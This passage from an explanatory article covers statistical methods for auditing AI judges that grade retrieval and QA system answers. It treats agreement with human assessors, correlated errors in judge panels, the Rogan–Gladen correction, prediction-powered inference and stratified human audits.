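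For 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. Agreement rose to 72%, but this is weak evidence that the judge was right, because a visible label can influence the person checking it. The two conditions also used different topics. An audit meant to measure a judge should hide the judge's verdicts from the graders.

The two sets of scores ranked whole systems similarly, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 when assessors worked from scratch and 0.79 to 0.82 when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The editing condition had more agreement on single sentences but less on the ranking, perhaps because it covered fewer topics.

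The researchers then drew a random sample of 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and another person labelled them from scratch. On the sentences that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, agreed with the assessor 31% of the time, and chose the one label that neither had given 18% of the time. In the editing condition, the person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time.

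GPT-4o was right on about 78% of the sentences labelled from scratch and the assessors on about 70%, assuming that the new reader was always right and would also have confirmed every label on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. Those assumptions are generous, since a single reader can also make mistakes. But the researchers found plausible errors on both sides. GPT-4o confused police with security specialists and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. Assessors missed evidence in the middle of a passage, and some may have relied on their own knowledge of the topic.

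### Scores that follow the question

Correlation has another weakness when an audit covers only one system. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested metrics from four software libraries on a telecommunications company's retrieval system. Employees wrote 96 questions in French, and two raters graded the system's answers from 1 to 5. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.85.

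A metric from the RAGChecker library that is supposed to measure retrieval had a suspiciously high correlation, nearly 0.7, with the raters' scores for the answers. With 96 questions, the true value could lie between about 0.58 and 0.79, but even 0.58 is high for a metric that should reflect only what the system found. A more direct measure of retrieval, the share of the reference passages' words that the system had retrieved, had a correlation of only 0.35 with the raters' scores.

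Brabant suggests that the metric partly tracks how hard a question is. A metric that ignored the answer and scored easy questions high and hard ones low would still correlate with people's scores, because people also tend to give higher marks to answers to easy questions. But it would be useless for comparing systems, because it would give every system the same score.

The remedy is to have people grade answers from at least two systems. For each question, the developer checks whether the metric scores the same system higher as people do, then averages this agreement over all questions. Differences in question difficulty don't affect the result because each comparison is between answers to the same question. An audit of a single system can still rule out a metric, since a metric with no correlation to people's scores isn't measuring what they care about.

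### Whether several judges are better than one

Some evaluations replace the single judge with a panel. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about scientific papers, counts an answer as correct if at least three of five judges accept it. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as judges. It accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer, and otherwise takes the judges' majority vote.

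Cao and colleagues had no human grades, so they used agreement among the judges as a substitute. On 610,500 answers, pairs of judges agreed 91.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.83. Multiplying 1,500 questions by 11 models and 37 retrieval settings also gives 610,500, so these figures seem to cover every answer, including those that contained the reference and didn't need a vote. Agreement was probably lower on the answers that the panel decided.

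Judges can agree often because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. If the judges erred independently, 91.8% agreement would mean each was right about 96% of the time. But three judges that all accept vague answers would agree just as often while being less accurate.

How much majority voting helps depends on how often the judges make the same errors. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would reach the right majority verdict 97% of the time, and five would reach it 99% of the time. If they always made their errors on the same items, the majority would be right 90% of the time, however many judges voted.

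Yang and colleagues asked the same model for a verdict several times and calculated the correlation between its errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always wrong together. On a test where the judge picks the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Voting could hardly have helped that model, because it was wrong more often than right, but the effect of correlated errors was general. Predictions that assumed independence typically missed a panel's real accuracy by 8 to 9 points, while predictions that used the measured correlation missed by less than one.

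Panels of different models also did worse than they would if their errors were independent. One possible reason, suggested by the TREC follow-up, is that models from different companies share labelling habits. On the disputed sentences, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o, and each model labelled about half of the sentences "partial support", whereas the new reader labelled half of them "full support". A panel can remove some random variation, but it can't replace human grades as evidence of accuracy.

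### Correcting the score

If an audit has measured s and c, a developer can undo the judge's errors. The previous section gave the observed score as s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. Writing q for the observed score and solving for p gives:

p = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

For the judge in that section, with a score of 63.6%, s of 0.96 and c of 0.85, the corrected score is 0.486 ÷ 0.81, or 60%. The formula is called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

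*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when a raw score is too high or too low. The two kinds of error cancel when a system's accuracy is (1 − c) ÷ (2 − s − c), which is 79% for this judge. The judge overrates systems below that accuracy and underrates those above it.

The accuracy of the corrected score depends on how accurately the audit measures c. If c were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the corrected score would be 57%, and if it were 0.90, it would be 62%. Measuring c to within five points takes about 200 wrong answers. A random audit of a system that is right 60% of the time needs about 500 answers to find that many.

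Dividing by s + c − 1 also magnifies every error. When s + c − 1 is 0.81, an error of one point in the observed score becomes 1.2 points in the corrected score. For a judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones, s + c − 1 is 0.10, and the same error becomes ten points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore combine three sources of uncertainty. The n answers that the judge scored are a sample, and so are the m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers in the audit. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected score is:

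[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. If the judge scored 1,000 answers and people graded 200 others from the same system, finding 120 correct and 80 wrong, the corrected score is 60% with a margin of 5.9 points. Scoring a million answers with the judge would only reduce the margin to 4.7 points, because people would still have graded only 200.

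The usual margin around the raw score ignores these errors. It would run from 60.6% to 66.6% and miss the true value of 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated such evaluations with a weaker judge, 10,000 times for each of 21 true accuracies. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few of the 21 values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the corrected intervals can be wide. On real human preferences between chatbots, they spanned 18 to 27 percentage points.

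Even in the most favourable case, where the system is right half the time, s and c must each be at least 85%, if they are equal, before a corrected judge can beat the plain average of the same number of human grades. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on the chatbot preferences was accurate enough to do this, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

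*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips s and c and measures the judge's average error directly. People grade a random sample of a system's answers, the judge grades the same sample, and the difference corrects the judge's score on the full set:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (people's score − judge's score on the audited answers)

If the judge scores the full set at 63.6% and an audited sample at 64%, but people score that sample at 60%, the corrected score is 63.6% minus the 4-point difference, or 59.6%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as accepting that judges are biased and removing the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge. Each extra answer the judge scores then reduces uncertainty without adding bias.

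A refinement called PPI++ starts from people's score and adds a fraction, λ, of the difference between the judge's score on all answers and on the audited ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value is lower for a worse judge, so a useless judge does little harm. For the judge in the example, it is about 0.84. The 95% margins for the four approaches, with the same 1,000 judged answers and 200 audited ones, are:

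| Method | Expected result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 63.6% | ±3.0 |
| People's grades only | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Correction with s and c | 60% | ±5.9 |
| Ordinary PPI | 60% | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±4.6 |

The judge's raw score has the narrowest margin of error, but its interval is centred on the wrong value. PPI++ gives an estimate about as precise as 440 human grades would give without a judge.

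PPI requires the audited answers to resemble the ones being scored, a drawback that Lee, Zeng and colleagues emphasize. The example judge overrates a system that is right 60% of the time by 3.6 points, but it underrates a system that is right 90% of the time, giving it 87.9%. Subtracting 3.6 points from that score would increase the error. The formula with s and c gives the right answer for both systems if the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are the same for both.

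### Why each system needs its own error rates

That condition often fails. In the *VersionRAG* audit, for example, every wrong answer the judge accepted came from one system. Suppose systems A and B are both right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 96% of correct answers from each. It rejects 95% of A's wrong answers but only 75% of B's, so their raw scores are 59.6% and 67.6%. A developer who pooled the two audits would use the average rejection rate, c = 0.85, and get corrected scores of 55.1% and 64.9%. The systems are equally accurate, but the correction would widen the gap between their scores from 8 points to nearly 10.

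Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows a severe real case. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of an exam benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. The index s + c − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

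| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared s and c | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own s and c | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with an audit of each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the interval did not reflect the added error. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when the judge is this poor.

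Judges given a reference answer usually do far better. The index for the *VersionRAG* judge is about 0.93. But the problem also arose on the benchmark's maths questions, where the index was between 0.40 and 0.52 and didn't clearly differ between the two models. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends that evaluations report s, c and s + c − 1 for each system, the difference between the systems with its confidence interval, and whether the systems share an audit. Checking whether the rates are stable requires auditing more than one system, but if they are, later evaluations with the same judge can reuse them and save labour.

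### Choosing which answers people grade

A random sample wastes much of the graders' time on answers that everyone would accept. The *VersionRAG* researchers instead graded more answers where they expected mistakes and weighted each group by its true size. The table applies this method to the rule and the judge in the previous section, with invented figures for an audit of 200 out of 1,000 answers. More than half of the 200 come from the two groups on which the rule and the judge disagree:

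| Rule | Judge | All answers | Graded by people | Correct | Estimated correct in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 420 | 42 | 42 | 420 |
| rejects | accepts | 216 | 100 | 72 | 156 |
| accepts | rejects | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| rejects | rejects | 360 | 54 | 3 | 20 |

The last column is each group's size multiplied by the share of its answers that people found correct. It adds up to 600 correct answers out of 1,000, or 60%. By the same calculation, the judge accepted 576 of the 600 correct answers and rejected 340 of the 400 wrong ones, so s is 0.96 and c is 0.85.

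Without the weights, the same audit would make the corrected score 12 points too low. People found 79 wrong answers among the 200, and the judge had rejected only 51 of them, which suggests a c of 0.65. The raw counts put s at 0.94. Correcting the judge's 63.6% with these rates would give 48%.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a check of an image judge against labels from four people. The researchers chose equal numbers of images for each judge score and each version of the system, although the distribution of scores differed between versions. They weighted each label by the inverse of its image's chance of selection. Without the weights, the estimate of the judge's bias for one version would have been off by more than 0.38 points. With them, the judge was on average 0.067 points stricter than people, and its bias did not differ detectably between versions.

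The weighted audit in the table has a margin of about 3 points, compared with 6 or 7 for a random sample of the same size. The true margin is slightly larger, because the calculation assumes that the group both methods accept contains no errors. Finding no mistakes among 42 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%, or 29 wrong answers. This is a reason to check more than a handful of answers from the groups where the rule and the judge agree. Mistakes that both make, such as accepting an outdated reference, also appear only in those groups.

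Uneven sampling relies on a guess about where the judge's errors are. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of choosing answers for people to grade, using data that included 19 systems that answer questions with citations. Sampling some groups more heavily reduced the error in some cases but increased it when the answers the judge scored confidently were a mixture of good and bad. They recommend starting with a proportional sample from each group and a weighted average, and switching to uneven sampling only with evidence that it helps.

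The sample that people grade also shouldn't be used as a test set. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) built a benchmark largely from cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with existing labels. It notes that such a set is harder than normal and that Claude's own score on it needs a caveat.

To compare two systems, people should grade their answers to the same questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the variance of the estimated gap as the variance of the per-question difference divided by the number of questions. Suppose one system is right 65% of the time and the other 60%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions. Grading 200 shared questions gives a margin of error of 5.3 points for the gap, compared with 9.5 points for 200 separate questions per system. Even with shared questions, 200 are not quite enough to distinguish a five-point gap from chance, so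 people would need to grade a few more.
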